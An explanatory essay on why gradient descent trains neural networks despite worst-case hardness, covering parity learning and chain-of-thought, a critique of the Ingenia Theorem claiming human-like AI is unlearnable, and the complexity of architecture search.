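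Engineers rarely need to know whether they have reached a stationary point. They stop when the error on new examples is low enough or no longer worth reducing, which can happen while the slope is still well above zero. A stationary point can also have a high error, so finding one quickly would not guarantee a good model. Whether gradient descent reaches a low error depends on the network and the dataset, and researchers have mostly found out by running the training.

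## Why does gradient descent work on a problem that is hard in general?

Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers routinely use gradient descent, which relies only on the local slope of the error, to train networks with billions of weights. Researchers have several explanations for its success, each of which holds for some networks and some data. On a few tasks, gradient descent fails much as the theory predicts.

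### The loss landscape

A network's loss landscape is its error as a function of all its weights. With only two weights, we can picture it as hilly ground, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its error, measured as half the squared difference, is (1 − ab)²/2. The error is zero wherever ab = 1, so the lowest points, or global minima, form a curve. The slope is also zero at a = b = 0, where the error is 1/2. From there, increasing both weights lowers the error, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so this point is a saddle.

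Other landscapes also have spurious local minima, which are valley bottoms that are higher than the landscape's lowest point. Gradient descent can't leave one unless its steps are large or noisy enough to cross the rim. The steps are usually somewhat noisy because developers estimate the slope from a random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A saddle has a way down, but gradient descent can take a long time to find it if the saddle is flat. In the example above, if both weights start at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent gets close to a minimum in about 30 steps. If the network instead multiplied its input by ten weights, all starting at 0.1, the initial slope for each weight would be the product of the other nine, or 10<sup>−9</sup>, and gradient descent would need more than 100 million steps.

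Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a bigger obstacle than local minima when a network has many weights. The high-error plateaus around saddle points can slow training so much that it appears to have reached a minimum. A rough calculation shows why local minima might be rarer than saddle points. At a local minimum, the error can't fall in any direction. If a coin toss decided whether the error rose or fell in each of 100 directions, the probability that it rose in all of them would be about 10<sup>−30</sup>. But real error surfaces aren't random in this way, and some networks do have many local minima that aren't global.

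### More weights than the data require

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, a network with about 1.65 million weights learned every random label, then scored 9.78% on new images, which is no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 85.75%. Learning the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.20% of the random labels without any changes to its settings.

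Most of the networks the researchers tried could fit data with random labels, so the ease of fitting can't depend on a pattern in the labels. One exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit the random labels when they added a penalty on large weights.

The networks had many more weights than there were images, and with enough weights, fitting the data requires no search. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n different examples with d inputs each. The weights are easy to calculate:

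1. Choose d input weights that turn each example into a different number, and sort the examples by that number.
2. Create one ReLU per example, which outputs 0 until the number passes a threshold just below that example.
3. Set the n output weights one at a time. The first example activates only the first unit, so its label determines the first output weight. The second example activates two units, and we already know the weight of one of them, and so on.

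For example, suppose the three numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and the labels are 5, 0 and 7. The output weights are then 5, −10 and 12. For the third example, the network outputs 3 × 5 − 2 × 10 + 1 × 12 = 7, which matches the label. Blum and Rivest's proof that training is NP-hard used a network with too few nodes to fit the examples this way.

Gradient descent doesn't use this recipe, so we also need a reason to expect it to find a fit. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent shrinks the training error exponentially towards zero for networks with one very wide hidden layer of ReLUs and random starting weights, as long as no two inputs are parallel.

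The proof also shows why width helps. The network adds up the outputs of m hidden units, each with a plus or minus sign, and divides the total by √m. To change the final output by 1, each unit's contribution only has to move by 1/√m in the right direction, because the total then moves by √m, and dividing by √m gives 1. With a million units, that is about a thousandth per unit.

Such small changes rarely move a ReLU between its flat and sloping parts, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The squared error of a linear function is shaped like a bowl or a trough, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Reducing the error on one example could still increase it on another, but Du and colleagues show that when no two inputs are parallel, the random units respond to the examples differently enough for all the errors to shrink together.

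The number of hidden units the proof requires grows like n<sup>6</sup>, where n is the number of training examples. Even ignoring other factors, 1,000 examples would require 10<sup>18</sup> units, far more than any real network has. Du and colleagues expected a more careful analysis to reduce this number. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song, proves convergence for deep networks and also relies on very wide layers.

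These theorems explain why large networks can fit their training data, but they apply to random labels as well as true ones, so they don't explain why the networks predict well on new examples. They also don't apply well to large language models. DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion word fragments, or 20 for each weight. It can't have fitted them all exactly, and it didn't need an exact fit to work well.

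### Bad minima in small networks

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a task for which a perfect fit exists. A target network sums the outputs of k ReLUs, and a second network of the same kind learns to imitate it on random inputs. For each pair of network sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. Whenever it got stuck, they used exact arithmetic to prove it was next to a spurious local minimum.

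| ReLUs in the target | Runs stuck with the same number of ReLUs | With one extra | With two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

If the learner has no extra units, gradient descent gets stuck, and more often as the networks grow. Two extra units were enough to keep it from getting stuck in every case tested, up to 20 units in total.

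The six-unit case suggests why. Five of the units had each nearly learned one target unit, while the sixth pointed away from the remaining target unit. Any small change to the sixth unit raised the error, but an extra unit could grow towards the remaining target. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of these minima into saddle points.

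The stuck networks were also fairly accurate. With 20 units, their average error was 0.033, about 99% lower than the error of about 3.4 for a network that always gave the average answer. They might have been accurate enough for an engineer who only needed a good approximation.

A landscape without bad minima doesn't guarantee fast training either. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs in a branching tree. They proved that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that produce its output is a global minimum. This holds even for targets that gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable time.

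Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddles instead. In one of their problems, a network must learn whether the number of 1s among n input bits is odd. Near a certain half-learned solution, moving the weights by a small distance r lowers the error by at most a constant times r<sup>n/2+1</sup>. With 64 bits and r = 0.1, that limit is a constant times 10<sup>−33</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−2</sup> at an ordinary saddle.

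### When being nearly right doesn't help

The parity of a group of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. In a parity-learning task, someone secretly chooses k positions out of n. The learner sees random strings of n bits, each labelled with the parity of the bits in those k positions, and has to learn to predict the label.

If 3 positions out of 100 are hidden, there are 161,700 possible groups, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With 20 hidden positions, there are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 17,000 years.

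Most searches of this size are manageable because partly correct answers score better than completely wrong ones. Suppose the label were instead the majority vote of bits 1, 2 and 3. Predicting the label from bit 1 alone would be right 75% of the time, so a learner could find the three bits one by one. With parity, a learner that has found bits 1 and 2 but not bit 3 is right exactly when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. A learner that picks three wrong bits is also right half the time. Of the 161,700 possible groups of three bits, one scores 100% and all the others score 50%.

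Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of a random subset of the input bits, where the subset could be of any size. The networks were large enough to represent every such parity, but at around 30 input bits they did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

This is because the slope contains almost no information about which group is hidden. For each weight, the slope depends on the correlation between the labels and some function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so no function can correlate well with many of them. If we scale the function to a standard size, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, so the typical correlation is at most about 1/33,000. It takes about a billion examples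 to distinguish this from zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help. They did not think local minima were the problem.

This does not quite prove that SGD must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden group from the gradients on individual examples. The information disappears when we average those gradients over many examples and round the result.

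Parities of fewer bits are easier to learn. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of 2 to 4 hidden bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, every kind solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In most cases, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly rose to 100%.

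None of a million runs finished unusually early, so the networks were not finding the solution by random search. The weights were changing slowly during the plateau, even though the error wasn't. A unit that adds up all the bits is very weakly correlated with the parity of any small group of them, so the slope is slightly different for the hidden bits than for the others.

For one simple type of unit and an even number k of hidden bits, Barak and colleagues show that detecting this difference takes about n<sup>k−1</sup> examples. With 100 bits, that is about 100 examples for two hidden bits and a million for four, ignoring constant factors. The number of training steps in their experiments also grew roughly as a power of n, and the exponent rose as n increased. For 20 hidden bits out of 100, the formula gives about 10<sup>38</sup> examples, which makes this approach infeasible.

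Yet around 80 examples would normally be enough to identify the 20 hidden positions, because each example rules out about half of the wrong groups. Each example also gives an equation about which positions are hidden, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 100 such equations by ordinary elimination in about a million steps. So gradient descent can fail on a problem that another method solves easily.

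Elimination stops working if some of the labels are wrong. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for learning noisy parities of many bits takes 2<sup>O(d/log d)</sup> steps, where d is the number of input bits. Researchers believe this problem is hard for every method, which is why some ciphers rely on it.

### Intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the learner also sees the steps that lead to the answer. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how a sequence of written steps can split a parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For 20 hidden bits, the first steps combine pairs of hidden bits, the next ones combine the results, and the last of the 19 steps gives the answer. If the training data include the result of every step, the learner only has to find one pair of values at a time, from at most 118 values, or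 6,903 possible pairs. The 19 searches therefore cover at most about 131,000 candidates, instead of 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a similar idea with pictures. Each example was a set of k images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. They trained one network on this label alone for 20,000 steps. They trained another on both this label and the direction of each line, for only 2,500 steps. The second network learned much faster, and for larger k the first made no progress.

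*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that without intermediate steps, methods that use slightly inaccurate gradients can't learn the parity of a large hidden subset of the input bits in a reasonable number of training updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits when the intermediate steps are written out.

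A partly worked solution can also help. In a chain of parities studied in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), showing the learner the earlier steps reveals one of the three bits it needs, leaving a two-bit problem. With 100 inputs, theory suggests this reduces the training examples needed from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring smaller factors.

Another option is a curriculum, in which the learner starts with easy versions of a task. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) considers chains of k lookups, where each result determines the next lookup. Many efficient methods learn only from averages over the data, and these need a number of examples that grows exponentially with k if they see only the final answers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs a number that grows only polynomially with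 k if it trains on chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in that order.

A network may not need worked steps once it has learned a task. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps, then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually removes them. The network could represent the direct solution from the start, but it needed the steps to learn it.

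Some functions can be learned one part at a time. Suppose bits are +1 or −1, and the label is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>. Each product is a parity, but a learner can find x<sub>1</sub> first because it lowers the error by itself, then x<sub>2</sub>, then x<sub>3</sub>. Theorists call these staircase functions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, argues that many structured functions are efficiently learnable even though the general case is hard. It warns that a function built from simple parts isn't necessarily learnable from inputs and outputs.

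Other favourable functions depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. Networks can learn some of these functions from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, but *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the exact thresholds are still unknown.

Real data may be easier to learn from because they contain many intermediate steps. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers a hierarchy of labels. The lowest labels are simple functions of the input, such as "this pixel is red". Each higher label, such as "curved line" or, further up, "leaf", is a simple function of lower ones. He proves that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn the whole hierarchy with a polynomial amount of data and computation, without being told which labels are simple. The highest labels can be very complicated, since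 for any circuit of reasonable size, some hierarchy of this kind includes the circuit's output.

Daniely suggests that people accidentally created such a hierarchy by filling the internet with text and images, which contain labels of every level of difficulty. This would explain why language models can learn things that would probably be impossible to learn from final answers alone. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem assumes that every training example comes with all of its correct labels, and Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually come with only one.

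*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) proves that a deep network can learn a certain family of hierarchical functions from ordinary inputs and outputs, without intermediate labels. This requires the final labels to provide a clear signal to each intermediate layer, which parities lack.

### How far the success carries over

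Gradient descent has trained networks that recognise photographs, translate languages and write working programs, even though training neural networks is NP-hard in the worst case. The same worst-case theorems applied to those tasks, so anyone who predicts that gradient descent will fail on a new task needs evidence specific to that task.

However, gradient descent's past success doesn't show that it will work on all other tasks. Developers put most of their effort into tasks on which training makes visible progress, so the record contains more successes than a random selection of tasks would. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent language and programming tasks contain parity-like parts. A research problem could resemble parity if it required five unusual ideas and any four of them were useless without the fifth. Most improvements to AI systems so far probably haven't been like this,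 since developers usually find changes that each help on their own.

If language models learn because people have written down so many of the intermediate steps, they may have more trouble learning abilities that no person has, because nobody knows the steps. A system might be able to produce its own. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a transformer that learns parities in phases, adding one bit at a time and starting each phase from its own internal result from the previous one. It did much better than a model that received only examples of increasing difficulty. But someone still had to choose the sequence of easier tasks, which is simple for parity and may be very difficult for a new area of science.

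AI systems can also use methods other than gradient descent. A language model that can run code could solve the noiseless 100-bit parity by writing a short program that does Gaussian elimination, even though training it on the examples would not work. If the labels were noisy, no known method would let the model or a human researcher solve the problem quickly.

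## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Some functions can't be learned quickly by any method, while others are easy for gradient descent. The search objection would be much stronger if human behaviour provably belonged to the first group, as van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do, but they argue that nobody can find that program from data in a realistic amount of time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) instead holds that mathematics can't adequately model systems like the human mind at all.

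### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. For each situation s, there is a set B<sub>s</sub> of behaviours that people might show, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples, each consisting of a situation and a human behaviour, from a distribution D. She also has a limit K on the length of her program, which represents the memory she has available. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

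Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show 256 of them in any given situation, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time.

The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it must not shrink faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed power d. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup>, a program that is right 25.01% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success, δ(n), meets the same condition.

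### Perfect or no better than chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a limit k and a source of samples, each consisting of n bits and a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- Some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- No program of length at most k is right more than a fraction 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n^(1−c)</sup> of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

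The extra term in the second case is negligible for large n. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, it is about 10<sup>−30</sup>. The problem is to decide which case holds. This can be hard even though the cases are so different, because in the first case the labels may look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. So if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even ones that use randomness, no fast method always gets it right.

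Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning that worked for every distribution. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string of n bits as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour, and set K = k.
2. Run the method many times on fresh samples to get many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on new samples and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program is clearly right more than half the time, and "chance" otherwise.

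For example, suppose the method succeeds in 1% of its runs, and a successful run produces a program that is right 51% of the time. In the perfect case, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. Testing each candidate on 250,000 samples is enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length is noticeably better than a coin toss, so a candidate could pass only by luck. The whole procedure is fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

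The proof depends on the length limit. In the chance case, a program longer than k might still predict every label, for instance by storing them in a table. If Dr. Ingenia's method could return such a program, its success wouldn't show which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that an engineer can buy more memory and so raise K. But their proof does not cover an engineer who can use a program far longer than the shortest one that works. The evidence that such an engineer would also fail on some tasks comes from the cryptographic theorems about learning, which apply to predictors of any form.

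### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They accept that these systems look impressive, but expect the likeness to human minds to disappear under rigorous testing. In their view, a system's errors cannot be kept small, and it will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves.

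They also describe building human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who claims the search is bound to succeed needs a fast procedure that provably finds a human-like system if one exists, and their theorem rules that out.

A thing can be possible in principle and still never be built. But a search can succeed without a procedure that is guaranteed to work, as when engineers run satisfiability solvers on industrial formulas. The theorem counts against human-like AI only if human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

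### One distribution or all of them

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto makes this gap the main point of *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He observes that D changes its meaning during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from.

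| | AI-by-Learning as introduced | The proof | Sorting photographs by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | What a person faces | Any string of n bits | A photograph |
| Behaviour | What a person might do | 0 or 1 | "Dark" or "bright" |
| Distribution | How people actually behave | Any that a fast program can sample from | Photographs with correct labels |

A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the strange distributions that encode Perfect-vs-Chance, so it needn't solve that problem and there would be no contradiction. The proof is valid if we instead require a method that works for every distribution, but then it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

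Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs", the proof would imply that nobody can train an image classifier on ImageNet, but researchers did so in 2012. Because their success could be put down to luck, he also gives a simpler task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can solve this by averaging the pixels and finding the cut-off from some examples, yet the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

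Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, an easier job than any real engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her job harder by requiring her to succeed on every distribution. With both changes, her job isn't necessarily easier than the real one, so its difficulty may not be a lower bound.

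According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her co-authors imply that it matters that a fast program can sample from their distributions. This restriction does exclude some possibilities, since human behaviour must come from a process that runs in reasonable time. But it still allows distributions where people routinely produce strings that break the rules of their own language, and distributions where each behaviour is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to work backwards from.

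### How low the bar is

The definition of success provides further evidence that the hard distributions are unlike human behaviour. Suppose each situation is a question, and each behaviour is a reply of 100 letters and spaces. Nearly all of the roughly 10<sup>143</sup> possible replies are gibberish, so a random guess is almost never human-like. If "I don't know" is a natural reply to one question in fifty, a one-line program that always gives that reply beats chance by about two percentage points. That is far more than the theorem requires, so the program solves AI-by-Learning for this kind of conversation.

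No such shortcut can exist in the proof's hard cases, which are much less predictable than people. Always answering 1 must be right almost exactly half the time, and so must every other simple rule that isn't close to the hidden program.

It is therefore hard to accept van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems miss even this low standard. A chatbot passes if a small share of its replies are ones a person might have written. They cite studies in which careful tests exposed errors that people don't make. Those studies are good evidence that AI systems differ from people, but that is a much weaker claim. They add that anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their claim.

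A system can also be very accurate and be wrong in exponentially many situations. With 100 bits there are about 10<sup>30</sup> situations, so a system that erred once in a billion would still be wrong in about 10<sup>21</sup> of them.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy says that nobody, himself included, has shown whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn. He thinks it is conceptually possible to attempt a proof about real human behaviour, and describes the obstacles.

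A repaired theorem would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because a reduction has to produce instances that fit the definition. Defining a single distribution wouldn't be enough, because NP-hardness describes how the work grows over infinitely many instances. If people's behaviour comes from some fixed program, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program succeeds immediately. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but it exists, so the single case can't be intractable in the formal sense. The theorem would have to cover a whole family of distributions, perhaps the behaviour of every human mind that could exist, and show that the hard cases occur within that family.

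One way to look for hard cases is to note that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers. Van Rooij and colleagues mention this ability when they explain how powerful a model of human thought must be. Guerzhoy raises several difficulties:

- It isn't obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known ones and close relatives of these, and the code for those may already be in the training data.
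- If the data include the intermediate steps on paper, the task may become much easier, as it does with parity.
- If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting, since another person couldn't predict the coded message either.

Another problem with this approach is that Dr. Ingenia's score is an average over situations, so a program that fails whenever someone encrypts a message can still score very well if people rarely encrypt messages.

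A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no method is better than the rest on an arbitrary problem, but a particular method may suit a particular problem. This is thought to be why convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, are easy to train on photographs. Van Rooij seems to have allowed for inductive bias in a talk reported by the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024). In that account, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

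Children are a problem for any version of the claim, because if thought is computation, a child's development is a computation that turns limited experience into human behaviour in under twenty years. Children begin with brains that evolution has adapted to the task, so their success doesn't show that engineers can find an equally good starting point. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases for human-level AI, but knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

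### Later statements

Van Rooij and Guest restated their position in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The article relies on the 2024 theorem and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The conclusion is, if anything, stronger than before. In Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", and that even astronomical resources wouldn't get companies close.

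Much of the article's advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Guest points out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain why tides happen, so a system that predicts what people will say may not explain how they think. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful about using AI systems as theories of the mind or as substitutes for human participants, but it is irrelevant to how capable the systems can become.

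Other researchers dispute the idea that AI systems only look like minds. Tremblay (2026) argues in the literature review *Shared Minds* that human and artificial cognition work in comparable ways, since both rely on statistical processing and approximation. This disagreement is about existing systems and does not affect the theorem.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It concludes that even the arguments that can be formalized are far from provable, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because the complexity results concern the worst case. It argues that formalizing them is still worthwhile because doing so exposes hidden assumptions. This happened with the Ingenia Theorem, where Guerzhoy could locate the gap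 only because van Rooij and colleagues had written down exactly what they were proving.

### AI systems that design AI

If the theorem applied to human behaviour at all, it would also apply to AI systems that design other AI systems, although they are not part of its statement. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any means, so she could have one AI system build a better one, which builds another. As long as the whole chain runs in polynomial time, it counts as a single fast method and the proof covers it, so recursive self-improvement would not be a way around the theorem.

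However, a system that designs better AI doesn't have to behave like a person. AlphaZero learned chess without imitating human games. Similarly, an AI system that works on training methods can measure whether a change lowers a model's error on new text, even if a human engineer would not have proposed that change.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to separate abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, and argue that building a mind piece by piece can't work either. They reason that if engineers could build all the pieces quickly, putting them together would have to be intractable, because otherwise building the whole mind would be tractable. This follows only if building the whole mind is intractable, which is in dispute. Even if it is, a system with some human research skills and some that no human has could still find better training methods.

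A repaired theorem would matter most to people who expect AI systems to take over all of AI research by learning from records of what human researchers do. It would matter much less for systems that learn from the results of their own experiments, because they would not be learning to imitate human behaviour.

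## Is finding the best architecture, code or chip layout intractable in theory?

An AI system that learns from its own experiments still has to choose which ones to run. There are far more possible network designs than it could ever test, so critics conclude that no search could find the best one. The same objection applies to computer code and chip layouts.

### How large the space is

Suppose a network has seven nodes in a row, and each node may send its result to any later one. There are 21 possible connections, each present or absent, so there are 2<sup>21</sup>, or about two million, possible wirings. If each of the five middle nodes performs one of three operations, there are about 510 million designs. With twelve nodes, the same count gives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> designs.

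Some of these designs are useless because no path leads from input to output, and others are duplicates with the nodes in a different order. But the spaces researchers search are just as large. *On the performance of deep learning for numerical optimization* (2020) lists several, ranging from about a billion designs to 10<sup>28</sup> for NASNet, an image classifier from Google.

The difficulty of a search depends on how much each test reveals about the untested candidates, not just on how many there are. A hundred names can stand in about 10<sup>158</sup> different orders, but a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than 600 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a large share of the remaining orders.

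### A search inside a search

In architecture search, even one test is expensive. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) states the task as a problem with two levels:

- The outer problem is to choose the architecture a that minimises L<sub>val</sub>(a, w*(a)).
- The inner problem is to find w*(a), the weights that minimise L<sub>train</sub>(a, w).

L<sub>train</sub> is the error on the training examples, and L<sub>val</sub> is the error on separate validation examples. The outer problem uses the validation examples because a large network can memorise its training data. If a small network gets 5% of the training examples and 8% of the validation examples wrong, while a large one gets 0% and 12% wrong, the small one is the better choice.

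*Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that solving the inner problem for a single candidate can take days. The outer problem also has no slope for gradient descent to follow, because each connection is either present or absent.

Theorists call problems of this form bilevel. According to *Difference of convex algorithms for bilevel programs with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2021), they are NP-hard even when every function involved is linear. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the functions are polynomials, the problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. To check an answer, we have to confirm that no alternative to the inner solution is better.

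The outer score can also jump. Suppose the outer problem chooses a number x, and the inner problem chooses y between −1 and 1 to make xy as small as possible. The answer is y = −1 if x is slightly above 0 and y = 1 if x is slightly below 0, so a tiny change in x can flip y. If the inner problem is to minimise xy + y²/2 instead, the answer for small x is y = −x, which changes smoothly. Many algorithms with guarantees assume a bowl-shaped inner problem like this one, but Bolte and colleagues point out that real problems in machine learning often aren't like that.

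Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) showed in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* that a weaker condition can be enough. If the inner problem's slope is zero only at the lowest error, a simple method brings the slope of the outer score below ε in about 1/ε² steps, ignoring smaller factors. They also proved that a broad class of gradient methods can fail when the inner problem is convex but has flat stretches. Both results concern settings that vary continuously, so neither directly covers the choice between two wirings.

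### What theorists have proved about architectures

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, but that doesn't prove that architecture search, which is one kind of bilevel problem, is NP-hard. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, as satisfiability is when every clause has two terms. A proof would have to reduce a known NP-hard problem to architecture search.

There is a valid argument that architecture search is intractable in theory, but it isn't very informative. If the list of candidates contains only one network, searching the list means training that network, and finding an exact fit is NP-hard. All the difficulty then comes from training. Adding designs to the list can even make the task easier, because one of them may be easy to train. Blum and Rivest's seating problem became trivial once the designer could use a node that also received products of the inputs.

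Theorists have proved much less about how hard it is to choose an architecture. *On the Bounds of Function Approximations* (de Wynter, 2019) defines an Architecture Search Problem and calls it intractable because the number of designs grows exponentially with their length. That is a good reason not to try every design, but it isn't a reduction from a known hard problem. Sorting also has exponentially many candidates, yet it can be done quickly. The paper also proves that no program can find an exact match for every function. The proof relies on the fact that no program can always tell whether two others compute the same thing, and an engineer who can accept some error doesn't need such a program.

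A later paper, De Wynter's *An Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction* (2020), does give a reduction, though the paper had not been fully peer-reviewed. The problem is to choose the sizes of a fixed type of network, such as the width of each layer, to minimise the number of weights, the computation per answer and the error together. De Wynter proves that this is weakly NP-hard, meaning that the difficulty depends on very large numbers. Splitting a list of whole numbers into two piles with equal totals is also weakly NP-hard. If the totals are in the thousands, a computer can list every total a pile could reach, but with hundred-digit numbers the list would be impossibly long.

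De Wynter adds that the result needn't be a limit in practice, and offers an approximation algorithm. It sorts the designs by size, trains only some of them for a limited number of steps, and keeps the one with the best overall score. Its guarantee assumes that shallower networks always do at least as well as deeper ones after the same number of training steps, which is false for many real networks.

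Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, calls the complexity of optimising a network's structure "largely unexplored". The paper proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of hidden units with which a network of two hidden layers can imitate a given network. The proof hides a satisfiability formula in the network to be imitated:

1. Write the input, a number between 0 and 1, in binary, and treat each digit as the setting of one variable. For a formula with variables a, b and c, the input 0.101... means that a is true, b is false and c is true.
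2. Build a network that reads these digits and outputs 1 on a short stretch of inputs for each setting that satisfies the formula. If no setting satisfies it, the output is zero, apart from a tiny bump elsewhere that is too small to matter.
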